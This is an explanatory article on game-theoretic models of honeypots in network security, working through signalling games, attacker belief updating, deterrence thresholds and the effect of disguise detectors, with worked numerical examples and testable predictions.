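# When an attacker cannot tell a honeypot from a real system: game-theoretic models and how their predictions have fared

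## What does an attacker not know, and how does a game represent it?

A honeypot is a decoy computer that a defender puts on a network for intruders to attack. It does no real work and has no legitimate users, so any activity on it points to a break-in, and the defender records that activity to learn how intruders work. This depends on the intruder mistaking the decoy for a production system, a real machine that does an organisation's work and is worth compromising. Experienced intruders know that honeypots exist, so when they find a promising machine, they have to decide whether to attack it despite the chance that it is a trap.

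Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Since about 2010, researchers have used it to describe an intruder's doubt about whether a system is real and to work out how often a rational intruder would attack. *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011) presents an early model, and most later models follow its basic structure.

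### Honeypots and their disguises

Honeypots differ in how much they let an intruder do. A low-interaction honeypot is a program that imitates the few network services intruders request most often. It is cheap, and one physical computer can run many of them. Defenders use it mainly to notice attacks. A high-interaction honeypot is a working system with real services, often on a virtual machine that its operator can restore after a break-in. It costs more to run, and the operator has to stop intruders from using it to reach real machines, but it records far more of what an intruder does and is harder to recognise. The intruder's doubt can last well into an attack on a high-interaction honeypot, so the games probably fit this type better than the low-interaction type.

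Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007), in *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, give several reasons why an intruder would want to avoid a honeypot. A honeypot monitors conduct that is usually illegal, and it exposes attack methods that intruders guard closely, both for status and for use at a critical moment. The attack is also unlikely to achieve much, because the operator's controls generally keep it from spreading to other machines. They add that a few intruders who discover a honeypot may stay and fight it, out of anger or because they like the challenge.

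Nobody uses a honeypot, so if left alone it looks idle, which makes it a poor lure. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) describes defenders who run programs that simulate user activity so that the decoy looks busy. If intruders shun honeypots, a defender can also protect a production system by making it resemble one. Rowe and colleagues call such a machine a fake honeypot and compare the treatment to a vaccination. They suggest that merely spreading stories about fake honeypots would help, because the stories make every machine more suspect. A honeypot that intruders have identified may still be useful because, according to *Honeypot Deception Tactics*, what they learned about it can protect a production system that the defender later installs in its place.

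An intruder cannot tell what a machine is just from how it looks, because a busy machine may be a decoy with simulated users and an apparent honeypot may be a real system, such as the payroll server.

### The attacker's decision

Call what a machine really is its type. There are two types here, honeypot and production system, and in the simplest model the attacker has two actions, attack or withdraw. That gives four outcomes:

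| | Production system | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | gain of G | loss of L |
| **Withdraw** | 0 | 0 |

G is the attacker's net gain from attacking a production system, and L is the loss from attacking a honeypot. In Pawlick and Zhu's *Deception by Design* (2015), G is the benefit of compromising a real machine minus the cost of attacking, and L is that same cost plus a penalty for attacking a decoy. The defender gains when it observes an attack on a honeypot or when the attacker leaves a production system alone, and loses when a production system is compromised.

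Let h stand for the attacker's prior, the probability they give to "this is a honeypot" before seeing anything about the machine. Attacking then pays, on average,

(1 − h) × G − h × L,

and withdrawing pays nothing. Suppose that G and L are both 10 units and h is 0.3. An attack is worth 7 − 3 = 4 units on average, and the attacker should go ahead.

The payoff of zero for withdrawing is a simplification, because an attacker who leaves one machine normally tries another. Rowe and colleagues build their own model around that alternative and measure everything in minutes. In their example, a full attack takes 31 minutes, including the initial look around, and breaking into a honeypot is worth a fifth as much as breaking into a real system. An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that the machine is a honeypot should start again elsewhere if a little over 18 minutes of work remain. The calculation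 is useful, but its central decision is made by one person facing fixed odds, and it does not explain why the machine looks as it does. The model would need a second decision-maker to explain that, a defender who chooses the machine's appearance while expecting the attacker to be suspicious of it.

### Harsanyi's lottery

Once the defender is included, the attacker's best choice depends on what the attacker thinks the defender is doing. That depends on what the attacker thinks the defender thinks the attacker believes about the machine, and so on without end. Game theorists say a game has incomplete information when players lack facts about the game itself, such as one another's payoffs. For a long time, this regress kept theorists from making much progress on such games.

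In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, the economist John Harsanyi (1967) replaced the original game with one that begins with a lottery. Chance draws the facts that are in doubt, each player sees only part of the result, and all players know the odds. Nobody has to specify an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, because a single set of probabilities generates all of them. The new game has complete information, since everyone knows its rules and odds, but players still don't know the full result of the lottery, just as card players know the deck but cannot see each other's hands. Game theorists call this imperfect information, and they already had tools for it in 1967.

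In a honeypot game, Harsanyi's lottery draws the machine's type, which is a honeypot with probability h and a production system with probability 1 − h. The defender sees the result, but the attacker knows only h. Harsanyi also offered a second reading, in which chance draws the players from a population of mixed types. This fits honeypots even better, because an intruder scanning a network in effect draws a machine from a population, some fraction of which are decoys. Pawlick and Zhu set up their game this way, with a fixed ratio of honeypots to normal systems.

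The device requires attacker and defender to agree on h, which matters for anyone who wants to test the models. In a real network the defender knows how many decoys there are, while the attacker has only an estimate from experience and rumour. Harsanyi extended his theory to cases where players' probabilities conflict, but the standard honeypot games still assume agreement. They also assume that the defender knows G and L. Harsanyi's scheme allows for several types of attacker, including those who enjoy fighting a honeypot, but the basic honeypot game leaves them out.

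### Messages and beliefs

After the lottery, the defender decides how the machine will look. Game theorists call this choice a message, whether or not it is truthful. The attacker sees the message and decides whether to attack. A game in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed player responds to it is called a signalling game. Each player's strategy covers every situation that player could face. The defender's strategy gives the probability of each message for each type of machine, and the attacker's gives the probability of attacking after each message. These probabilities can be zero or one, so a strategy can also prescribe a definite choice.

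After seeing the machine, the attacker uses Bayes' rule to revise h. The revised probability, called the posterior, is the probability that a machine is a honeypot and looks like this one, divided by the probability that a machine looks like this one.

The following example shows how much a single observation can change an attacker's belief. Suppose the defender disguises every honeypot as a production system and leaves the production systems alone. All machines then look alike, so the attacker learns nothing from the message. But the attacker also has an imperfect test for disguises, whose result the literature calls evidence and treats as separate from the message. The test raises an alarm on 90% of disguised honeypots (its true-positive rate, β) and on 30% of undisguised production systems (its false-positive rate, α). Pawlick and colleagues use these two rates in their example. Suppose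 also that h is 0.3 and there are 100 machines.

- Of the 30 honeypots, 27 set off the alarm and 3 do not.
- Of the 70 production systems, 21 set off the alarm and 49 do not.

The attacker who gets an alarm is looking at one of 48 machines, 27 of them honeypots, so the posterior is 27/48, or about 0.56. If the test stays silent, the machine is one of 52, of which 3 are honeypots, and the posterior is about 0.06. In symbols, the belief after an alarm is

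hβ / (hβ + (1 − h)α).

Even if a test detects nine honeypots in ten, a system that triggers an alarm is only slightly more likely than not to be a honeypot, because production systems are more common and produce many false alarms. The alarm can still change the attacker's decision. With G and L both at 10 units, attacking is worth 4 units before the test, −1.25 after an alarm, and about 8.8 if there is no alarm.

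This calculation treated the defender's behaviour as fixed. A defender who knows that attackers run such tests might disguise fewer honeypots, which would change the figures used in Bayes' rule.

### What counts as an equilibrium

Game theorists solve for both players' strategies together by looking for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of a strategy for each player and the attacker's beliefs about the machine's type. In equilibrium, whether the machine is real or a honeypot, the defender cannot do better by sending a different message, given how the attacker responds. The attacker cannot do better by choosing a different action, given their beliefs. Those beliefs follow from the prior and the defender's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

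If the defender's strategy never gives a machine a certain appearance, the attacker cannot use Bayes' rule to form a belief about a machine that has it, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. The definition of equilibrium then permits any belief. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of MIT course slides, gives this freedom as the reason signalling games often have many equilibria.

Equilibria fall into three kinds according to how much the message reveals, as a used-car sale from *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) illustrates. The seller knows whether the car is good (a "peach") or bad (a "lemon"). The buyer does not, but can see whether the seller offers a warranty. If owners of peaches offer one and owners of lemons do not, the buyer can tell the two apart, and the equilibrium is separating. If no seller offers a warranty, the equilibrium is pooling, and the buyer learns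 nothing and relies on the prior. An equilibrium can also be partially separating. For example, if every peach and some lemons come with a warranty, a warranty makes a peach more likely but does not prove it.

A warranty can separate peaches from lemons because it costs the owner of a lemon more in repairs, and because the owner of a peach wants the buyer to know the truth. Neither condition holds in the basic honeypot game, where messages cost nothing and neither type of machine serves the defender well once the attacker has recognised it. If every machine looked like what it was, attackers would attack the apparent production systems and leave the rest, so the defender would do better to make a production system look like a honeypot. Honesty therefore cannot be an equilibrium. Consistently swapping the disguises fails for the same reason, since attackers would learn that each machine is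 the opposite of what it appears to be. Pawlick and Zhu accordingly find no separating equilibrium in this game, but their result assumes that disguise is free. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) describes a model by Çeker and others in which the defender pays for each disguise and separating equilibria exist under some conditions.

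Pawlick and colleagues give an example of partial separation. With h at 0.28, their defender leaves a honeypot looking idle about 47% of the time and makes a production system look idle about 9% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an idle-looking machine is then a honeypot with probability 0.67, and a busy-looking one with probability 0.18. The attacker learns something from the machine's appearance but still cannot be sure which kind it is.

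### What the game predicts

Pawlick and Zhu recommend game theory for the study of deception partly because it yields "quantitative, verifiable predictions". For honeypots, the main prediction is the attack rate, which is the share of encounters in which the attacker goes ahead, and how it changes with h. In the basic game, every attacker attacks when h is below a threshold prior that depends only on G and L, and none attacks when h is above it. When the attacker randomizes between actions in equilibrium, the prediction is how often they take each action. In the example with h at 0.28, an attacker who gets an alarm on a busy-looking machine withdraws about 83% of the time.

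Having many equilibria could spoil such predictions, because the model might then allow any attack rate. The basic game avoids this problem because, as Pawlick and Zhu show, the attacker ignores the disguise and acts the same way whether the defender pools by making every system look like a production system or by making every system look like a honeypot.

Most of these models take h as a fixed fact about the network. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) treats the share of honeypots as the defender's choice, so the link between h and the attack rate matters for design as well as theory. A researcher needs to know h, G and L to check a predicted attack rate, but can test whether attacks become rarer as honeypots become more common by changing h and holding everything else fixed. In a laboratory game, the experimenter can set h, G and L.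 On the open internet, researchers can record what intruders do but have to guess the odds and payoffs the intruders had in mind.

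## How many honeypots does it take to deter a rational attacker?

Carroll and Grosu presented their honeypot game at a conference in 2009 and published the journal version, *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security*, in 2011. As is usual in such models, chance first determines whether a machine is a real system or a honeypot. The defender can then disguise either type as the other. The attacker can attack, withdraw, or test the machine and use the result to choose between the two.

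According to Pawlick and Zhu, the test adds a cost whatever the machine turns out to be, but reduces the attacker's loss if it is a honeypot. Whether testing is worthwhile depends on h. Suppose that G is 15, L is 22, and a test costs 2 units and prevents the attacker's whole loss on a honeypot. If h is below about 0.09, the test saves less than it costs on average, and the attacker should attack without testing. If h is above about 0.87, production systems are so rare that the expected gain from finding one is less than the cost of testing, and the attacker should leave. Between those values, testing is best. A more costly test is best over a narrower range of h, and one that costs 9 units is never best.

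Carroll and Grosu found no separating equilibrium in this game. Pawlick and colleagues report in their survey that the game has pooling and partially separating equilibria, and that in some of the partially separating ones the defender has a reason to reveal part of the truth about its machines.

Pawlick and Zhu kept the payoffs and most of the structure but removed the option to test, because they wanted to model detection as a chance event that can go wrong. The resulting game has two types, two messages and two actions, and its solution fits on a page.

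### The threshold

These are the payoffs in their worked example, with the attacker's first in each pair:

| | Production system | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 15, −10 | −22, 5 |
| **Withdraw** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The defender loses 10 units when an attacker compromises a production system and gains 1 when the attacker leaves it alone. An attack on a honeypot gives the defender information worth 5 units, and a honeypot that attackers ignore is worth nothing.

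Suppose for now that the machine's appearance tells the attacker nothing, so the attacker's belief is still h. Attacking is better than withdrawing if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

(1 − h) × G > h × L.

Moving the terms in h to one side gives G > h × (G + L), so the attacker should attack if

h < G / (G + L).

With these numbers, the threshold prior is 15/37, or about 0.41. If 40% of the machines are honeypots, an attack is worth 15 × 0.60 − 22 × 0.40 = 0.2 units on average, so a rational attacker attacks every machine. At 41%, an attack is worth about −0.17 units, so the attacker attacks none.

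A defender deciding what to buy may find the rule easier to use as a ratio. Honeypots deter the attacker once there are more than G/L of them per production system. Here G/L is about 0.68, so a network with 100 production systems needs 69 honeypots. If G and L were equal, the defender would need just over one honeypot per production system, and would need far more against an attacker who loses little by hitting a decoy. Only the ratio matters, so the payoffs can be in dollars, hours or arbitrary units.

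The cost of an attack counts twice in that ratio because the attacker incurs it on both kinds of machine. Raising it by 1 unit lowers G to 14 and raises L to 23. The threshold drops to 0.38, so 61 honeypots are enough to protect the same 100 production systems. In this model, then, making attacks more laborious across the whole network reduces the number of honeypots needed.

### Why the attacker ignores how machines look

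The derivation assumed that appearances are uninformative, and the defender's incentives justify that assumption. In any separating arrangement, one appearance draws attacks and the other does not, and each type of machine would do better with the other type's appearance. With these payoffs, a production system that switched would turn a loss of 10 into a gain of 1, and a honeypot that switched would earn 5 units instead of nothing. The game therefore has no separating equilibrium.

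Pooling can last, but only if attackers would also attack a machine that looked different from the rest. Suppose every machine on a network looks like a production system and 30% are honeypots. The attacker's belief stays at 0.30, below the threshold, so the attacker attacks. Because no machine looks like a honeypot, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what attackers would believe if they saw one that did. If they would withdraw from such a machine, the defender would disguise its production systems as honeypots, and the pooling would collapse. The equilibrium therefore requires attackers to put the probability that such a machine is a honeypot at 15/37 or less, so that they would attack it too.

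With 50% honeypots, the requirement is reversed. The attacker now withdraws from machines that look like production systems. If the attacker would attack a machine that looked like a honeypot, the defender would make its honeypots look that way and earn 5 units from each. The attacker must therefore assign a probability of at least 15/37 to such a machine being a honeypot, so that it withdraws from that machine too.

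Both beliefs are plausible. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to assume that an unexpected appearance carries no information, so the attacker believes an odd-looking machine is a honeypot with probability h. An attacker who reasoned about motives would make the same decision. In the network with 30% honeypots, only a production system could gain from scaring attackers off by looking strange, so a strange appearance is, if anything, a reason to attack.

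The argument also holds if the defender makes every machine look like a honeypot, and Pawlick and Zhu show that this does not change either player's average payoff.

Appearances can carry some information without changing anyone's behavior. Suppose 28 of 100 machines are honeypots, and 50 machines look like honeypots, of which 18 really are. A machine that looks like a honeypot is then one with probability 0.36, and a machine that looks like a production system is a honeypot with probability 0.20. Both figures are below the threshold of 0.41, so the attacker attacks either way and the defender has no reason to change anything. A difference large enough to affect the attacker's choice could not persist in equilibrium. If attackers hit one appearance more often than the other, every production system would take the one attacked less and every honeypot the one attacked more, which is a separating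 arrangement again. So in every equilibrium attackers treat both appearances alike, attacking everything when h is below the threshold and nothing when it is above. Pawlick and Zhu set aside the case where h exactly equals the threshold, since real parameters would almost never produce it.

### What the threshold is worth to the defender

The defender averages 5h − 10(1 − h) units per machine while attackers attack every machine, and 1 − h units once they attack none. The table gives both players' average payoffs per machine.

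| Share of honeypots | Attacker's choice | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | attack | 15 | −10 |
| 20% | attack | 7.6 | −7 |
| 40% | attack | 0.2 | −4 |
| 41% | withdraw | 0 | 0.59 |
| 60% | withdraw | 0 | 0.4 |
| 80% | withdraw | 0 | 0.2 |

The attacker's payoff falls smoothly to zero and stays there, because attacking and withdrawing are worth the same at the threshold. The defender's payoff jumps at that point from about −3.9 to about 0.6. In a network of 60 production systems and 40 honeypots, replacing one production system with a honeypot raises the defender's total payoff from −400 to 59.

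The defender does best just above the threshold, with a little over 40% honeypots and a little under 60% production systems. (One sentence in Pawlick and Zhu's paper gives the best share of production systems as 40%, but their analysis gives 60%.) Adding more honeypots lowers the average, because nobody attacks the extra ones and they do no work. For a defender with a fixed number of production systems, extra honeypots do no harm if they are free to run, but they waste money otherwise.

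Above the threshold, honeypots deter attackers and so record nothing, even though their purpose is to show how intruders work. A defender who wants recordings has to stay below the threshold and lose production systems, and with these payoffs the recordings never make up for the losses. Above about 69% honeypots, the defender would gain more from an attacker who hit every machine than from one who hit none, but a rational attacker who knew the proportion would not attack.

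Pawlick and Zhu add a warning about attackers who want to do harm. Just above the threshold, an attacker who attacks anyway loses far less than the defender does. With 41% honeypots, attacking the whole network loses the attacker about 0.17 units per machine and the defender about 4.4. Moving to 50% honeypots reduces the defender's payoff by only 0.09 units per machine and raises the attacker's loss to 3.5. The extra honeypots also guard against a mistake about G, the value to the attacker of attacking a production system. If G were 20 units, the threshold would be 48%, so 50% honeypots would still deter a rational attacker but 41% would not.

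### Predictions that an experiment could contradict

The model predicts that attacks stop suddenly as h rises. With the payoffs above, raising the share of honeypots from 10% to 30% should not change the attack rate, but raising it from 30% to 50% should cut the attack rate from 100% to zero. Most people would probably expect attackers to become steadily more cautious as honeypots become more common, which would produce a visible decline between 10% and 30%. An experiment with honeypot shares of 10%, 30% and 50% could distinguish between these predictions.

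It also implies that the attack rate should not change if an experimenter holds h fixed and changes only how the machines look.

How suddenly attacks drop is a better test of the model than the value of h at which they drop, because attackers who dislike risk would quit at a lower h than G/(G + L), but each would still switch from always attacking to never attacking. If attackers differ in what they hope to gain or fear to lose, their thresholds differ too, and the group's attack rate can fall gradually even though every member behaves exactly as the model predicts. A researcher therefore needs to follow individuals or give everyone the same payoffs.

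Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, object that signalling models of this kind use arbitrary payoffs, not tied to standard severity scores for software flaws or to estimates of financial loss. This is a fair criticism of the 41% figure, which follows entirely from the choice of 15 and 22. It applies less to the two predictions, since they hold for any positive G and L.

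### When disguise has a price

Both predictions depend on disguise being free. In an honest network, the defender gains 11 units by disguising a production system and 5 by disguising a honeypot. If each disguise costs more than it gains, the defender leaves its machines as they are, and the separating equilibrium that the free game ruled out becomes possible. Attackers can then tell the machines apart by appearance, so they attack every production system and no honeypots. The share of machines attacked is 1 − h, which falls linearly as honeypots are added.

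Disguising a production system as a honeypot has drawbacks in practice. Rowe and colleagues suggest planting traces of honeypot software on the system and moving its ordinary files elsewhere so that it looks little used. They also suggest that it could drop or alter network traffic, as honeypots do, which would be a nuisance to the people who work on it.

Çeker and others (2016) apply the model to denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a server with requests until its legitimate users cannot get through. In their game, each disguise lowers the defender's payoff. A production server imitates a honeypot by behaving as if it were slowing down and the attack had worked. The attacker can attack, retreat, or observe the server without attacking. Observing is never the best choice, because the game ends after one move and the attacker has no chance to use what they learn.

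They also try to use realistic numbers. They set the loss at 4,000 units for a compromised server and 600 for the attacker, based on an earlier study of how much processing such attacks require from each side. They set the loss from using a disguise at 50, then solve the game for many combinations of the attacker's traffic and the server's capacity.

When the attacker can send less than about half of what the server can handle, the defender doesn't use disguise, because it would prevent too little damage to be worthwhile. (Çeker and others caution that this figure may depend on their settings.) Attackers in this range attack only the production servers, or nothing if the server's capacity is very large. When the attacker's traffic is closer to the server's capacity, disguise is worthwhile and all machines look alike. The attacker then attacks everything or retreats from everything, as in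 the free game, and the share of honeypots again helps to decide which. With 90% honeypots, every case of indiscriminate attack in their results becomes a retreat, while with 10%, indiscriminate attacks spread to more cases. The threshold therefore still applies when the defender uses disguise.

*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* changes the assumption in another way. Workload determines whether its production systems are busy or idle, so the defender chooses only how honeypots look, and making one look busy takes extra resources. A busy machine is also worth more to both sides, because an attack does more damage to a busy production system and a busy honeypot records more. The attack rate falls in two steps, each at a different share of honeypots. The following figures illustrate this pattern, using one set of invented payoffs in the paper's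 formulas, with half of the production systems busy.

| Share of honeypots | Attacks on busy-looking machines | Attacks on idle-looking machines |
|---|---|---|
| below 23% | 100% | 100% |
| 23% to 39% | 70% | 100% |
| above 39% | 20% | 0% |

Between the two steps, attackers are warier of busy-looking machines, even though these are the more valuable targets, because honeypots imitate them. Above the upper step, attackers prefer the busy-looking machines. Attacks on these machines never stop completely in this model. If they did, honeypots would have no reason to look busy, every busy-looking machine would be a production system, and attackers would return. The attack rate settles at the level where a honeypot's expected gain from drawing an attack just offsets the resources it uses to look busy, so the fewer resources the imitation takes, the fewer attacks remain.

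The defender's best share of honeypots is still right beside one of the two steps, much as it is just above the single threshold in Pawlick and Zhu's game. The prediction of a sudden drop therefore holds in a weaker form when only honeypots can choose their appearance, but the prediction that attackers ignore appearances fails. If participants in an experiment respond to how machines look, the experimenter would need to know whether disguise was free before concluding that the participants had made a mistake.

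The basic game also assumes that the disguise is perfect. As Pawlick and colleagues point out in their work on leaky deception, ordinary signalling games assume deception is undetectable, but an attacker who can sometimes see through a disguise has a reason to treat some machines differently from others.

### When the attacker does not know h

The analysis so far also assumes that the attacker knows the share of honeypots. This assumption is common beyond Pawlick and Zhu's game. In a model by Durkota and others, which Pawlick and colleagues describe in their survey, the attacker knows how many honeypots the network contains but not which machines they are. In *A Differentially Private Game Theoretic Approach for Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (2020), the attacker likewise knows the number of systems of each kind but not which is which. Even in the learning process in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio*,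 where attackers learn from experience how honeypots tend to look, they know the share of honeypots from the start.

Attackers decide whether to attack based on the share of machines they believe are honeypots. Suppose half of a network's machines are honeypots but attackers think only a tenth are. They attack everything, and the defender averages −2.5 units per machine instead of the 0.5 the model predicts. The opposite mistake helps the defender. If a tenth of the machines are honeypots and attackers believe half are, they stay away, and the defender averages 0.9, which is more than any network could earn by deterring attackers who knew the true share. This puts a precise value on Rowe and colleagues' suggestion of spreading stories about fake honeypots, because a rumour that pushes attackers' beliefs past the threshold deters them as well as dozens of added honeypots would.

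Some theorists instead use hypergames, in which the players may have different ideas about what game they are in. *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense* (2020) models an attacker who may mistake a honeypot for a critical machine and try to reach it. The defender first works out which plan would look rational to an attacker with that mistaken belief, then rules out the moves such an attacker would never make and designs the deception around those that are left. This approach requires the defender to know what the attacker wrongly believes.

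For an experimenter, the number of honeypots on the network is a separate quantity from the number the attacker believes are there. Adding decoys without telling anyone should not change a rational attacker's behaviour until the attacker has some way of noticing them.

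## What changes when the attacker can test the machine?

Real disguises are rarely as good as those in the basic game. Pawlick and colleagues note that the traffic on a busy-looking honeypot may all come from one automated source, and that simulated users may not behave like people. An attacker may also recognize a production system that its defender has made to look idle, if something seems to be holding its users back.

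Pawlick and Zhu added such clues to the game in 2015 and worked out selected cases by computer. In 2018, Pawlick and colleagues solved the game in general and called it a signalling game with evidence. It adds a step to the basic game in which, after the defender chooses how the machine looks, a detector raises an alarm with probability β if the machine is disguised and α if it is not. The attacker sees both the machine's appearance and the detector's result before deciding.

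The detector can represent a tool the attacker runs or clues that any disguise gives off. Using it doesn't reduce the attacker's payoff, unlike the test in Carroll and Grosu's game. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes the detector as a second move by chance, because neither player controls it.

An alarm means that the machine is disguised, so it points to a honeypot if the machine looks busy and to a production system if the machine looks idle.

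### Updating twice

The attacker revises h twice, first for the machine's appearance and then for the detector's result. The arithmetic is easiest using the odds h/(1 − h), which is the number of honeypots per production system. With G still at 15 and L at 22, the attacker should attack when the odds are below G/L, or about 0.68.

With β at 0.9 and α at 0.3, as in the earlier example, the detector's result multiplies the odds as follows:

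| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Busy-looking machine** | × 3 | ÷ 7 |
| **Idle-looking machine** | ÷ 3 | × 7 |

The 3 is β/α, or 0.9/0.3, and the 7 is (1 − α)/(1 − β), or 0.7/0.1. The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence than an alarm here, because this detector raises many false alarms but rarely misses a disguise.

### Five ranges of the prior

Suppose first that every machine looks busy. Before the test, the attacker's odds that a machine is a honeypot are h/(1 − h). An alarm triples these odds, so attacking after an alarm is worthwhile only if they start below 0.68/3, or 0.23, which means that h is below 0.19. Silence divides the odds by seven, so a silent machine is worth attacking if they start below 0.68 × 7, or 4.8, which means that h is below 0.83.

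If every machine looks idle, the same reasoning gives two more limits. A machine that sets off an alarm is worth attacking as long as h is below 0.67, and a silent one only if h is below 0.09. These four limits divide the possible values of h into five ranges:

| Share of honeypots | How the defender makes machines look | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| below 9% | all busy or all idle | attacks everything |
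| 9% to 19% | all busy | attacks everything |
| 19% to 67% | a mixture for each type | attacks some machines of each type |
| 67% to 83% | all idle | withdraws from everything |
| above 83% | all busy or all idle | withdraws from everything |

When honeypots make up less than 9% or more than 83% of the machines, one type is so common that no test result can change the attacker's decision, and the game works as it did without a detector. Between 9% and 19%, the attacker still attacks everything, but only if all machines look busy. If they all looked idle, the absence of an alarm would be enough to make the attacker withdraw, and this outcome would break down for the reasons given below. The range from 67% to 83% is the mirror image.

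If β equals α, the detector is useless and all four limits equal the old threshold of 0.41. As the detector improves, the limits move apart and the middle range covers more of the possible priors.

When the attacker can test, a defender therefore needs more than G/L × β/α honeypots per production system to stop attacks entirely. With these numbers, a network with 100 production systems needs 205 honeypots, compared with 69 when the attacker cannot test.

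### Why pooling fails in the middle

Suppose that 28% of the machines are honeypots and that all machines look busy. The defender wants the attacker to attack honeypots and avoid production systems, but the attacker attacks only the silent machines, which include 70% of the production systems and 10% of the honeypots.

If the defender leaves one honeypot undisguised, so that it looks idle, it sets off a false alarm 30% of the time. An attacker who believes appearances unless there is an alarm will then mistake it for a disguised production system and attack it. It therefore draws three times as many attacks as a honeypot disguised to look busy, which gives the defender a reason to stop disguising honeypots.

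Attackers cannot prevent this by changing how they respond to idle-looking machines. To keep both types looking busy, they would have to attack idle-looking production systems at least 70% of the time and idle-looking honeypots at most 10% of the time, a ratio of at least seven to one. But they can tell idle-looking machines apart only by the test, which raises an alarm three times as often on production systems as on honeypots. No response to the test can make them attack idle-looking production systems more than three times as often as idle-looking honeypots, so pooling on a busy appearance cannot last.

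Pooling on an idle appearance fails because production systems would be attacked less often if they looked busy. The idle disguise sets off an alarm 90% of the time, so attackers would attack 90% of the disguised production systems. A production system that went back to looking busy would be honest, and attackers who trusted the test would attack it only 70% of the time.

Pawlick and colleagues prove that this happens for every detector except those whose two error rates are equal. There is no separating equilibrium either, for the same reason as in the basic game, so both sides have to randomize.

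### The defender's mixture

Let x be the share of honeypots that the defender leaves looking idle, and y the share of production systems that it makes look idle. The attacker randomizes only when attacking and withdrawing are equally good. With this detector, that happens after an alarm, because alarms are the weaker evidence. Two such situations exist, and each gives an equation.

For a busy-looking machine with an alarm, the expected loss from honeypots must equal the expected gain from production systems:

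h(1 − x)β × L = (1 − h)(1 − y)α × G.

For an idle-looking machine with an alarm, the condition is

hxα × L = (1 − h)yβ × G.

With h = 0.28, these equations become 5.544(1 − x) = 3.24(1 − y) and 1.848x = 9.72y. The second gives y = 0.19x, and substituting that into the first gives x = 0.47 and y = 0.09.

These shares match Pawlick and colleagues' example of partial separation and follow from the equations in their proof. The formulas in their theorem for this kind of detector instead give 77% and 6%, which would not leave the attacker indifferent. Zhang and colleagues reprint those formulas, so the two conditions above are a safer starting point for planning an experiment.

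In a network of 1,000 machines, 280 of them honeypots, the attacker faces this:

| Appearance and test result | Honeypots | Production systems | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, no alarm | 15 | 459 | attack |
| Busy, alarm | 134 | 197 | attack 17% of the time |
| Idle, alarm | 39 | 58 | attack 83% of the time |
| Idle, no alarm | 92 | 6 | withdraw |

In both rows with alarms, about 41% of the machines are honeypots, which is the threshold prior. The defender chooses its disguises so that an alarm always leaves the attacker undecided. Before the test, the attacker's beliefs about busy-looking and idle-looking machines lie exactly at the two ends of the middle range, 0.19 and 0.67, for any h within that range. If the share of honeypots rises, the defender makes more machines look idle, but what the attacker should believe about an idle-looking machine stays the same.

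### The 75% and 25% attack rates

The attacker must randomize so that the defender is indifferent between the two appearances. Let c be the probability that the attacker acts on an alarm by leaving a busy-looking machine alone or attacking an idle-looking one. Without an alarm, the attacker trusts the machine's appearance.

An idle-looking honeypot then draws an attack only if it sets off a false alarm that the attacker takes seriously, which has probability αc. A busy-looking honeypot draws one unless it sets off an alarm that the attacker takes seriously, so the probability is 1 − βc. Setting the two equal gives

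c = 1/(α + β),

which is 0.83 here. Attackers therefore attack honeypots at a rate of

α/(α + β) = 0.3/1.2 = 25%.

For production systems, both appearances lead to the same rate,

β/(α + β) = 0.9/1.2 = 75%.

The table is consistent with this. Attackers hit all 459 production systems in the first row, about 33 in the second and 48 in the third, for a total of 540 out of 720.

Neither formula contains h, so attackers should attack three quarters of the production systems and one quarter of the honeypots whenever honeypots make up between 19% and 67% of the systems. G and L, which are also absent from the formulas, determine where this middle range begins and ends and how the defender mixes its disguises. Within the range, attackers should attack a more valuable target no more often than a less valuable one.

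The overall attack rate does change with h, because the proportions of the two types change. For honeypot shares of 10%, 30% and 50%, the predicted rates are 100%, 60% and 50%, compared with 100%, 100% and zero without a detector. A gradual decline in an experiment would therefore count against the basic game but not necessarily against the game with evidence. To tell whether the model holds, an experimenter would need to record attacks on each type separately.

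The attacker's mixture produces the same attack rates for either appearance, so the attacker's average payoff does not depend on what the defender does. Pawlick and colleagues take this as a sign that the strategy would work against a defender who is not fully rational. When 28% of machines are honeypots, the mixture earns the attacker an average of 6.6 units per machine, compared with 4.6 for attacking everything.

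The 83% figure also has a weakness that mixed strategies generally share. After an alarm, the attacker does equally well by attacking or withdrawing, so its own payoffs give it no reason to choose that rate. The predicted rate is 83% because at any other rate the defender would change its disguises, and the attacker would then want to change too. A person who meets only a few machines, or whose opponent never adjusts, has little reason to settle on that exact rate.

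### When testing helps the defender

One would expect a defender who relies on deception to be worse off when attackers can detect it. Pawlick and Zhu found that this is not always so. In their example the detector is weaker, with β at 0.8 and α at 0.5, and the middle range runs from about 30% to 52% honeypots. Attackers in that range attack 62% of production systems and 38% of honeypots. These are the defender's average payoffs per machine, using the same payoffs as before:

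| Share of honeypots | Attacker cannot test | Attacker can test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5.5 | −3.5 |
| 35% | −4.75 | −3.1 |
| 40% | −4.0 | −2.7 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

From 30% to 40%, the defender gains from the attacker's test. An attacker facing these odds without a test attacks everything. The test makes the attacker selective, but it also makes mistakes, so they pass over 38% of the production systems. The defender gains 11 units for each one spared. The attacker also passes over 62% of the honeypots, but the defender loses only 5 units' worth of information on each.

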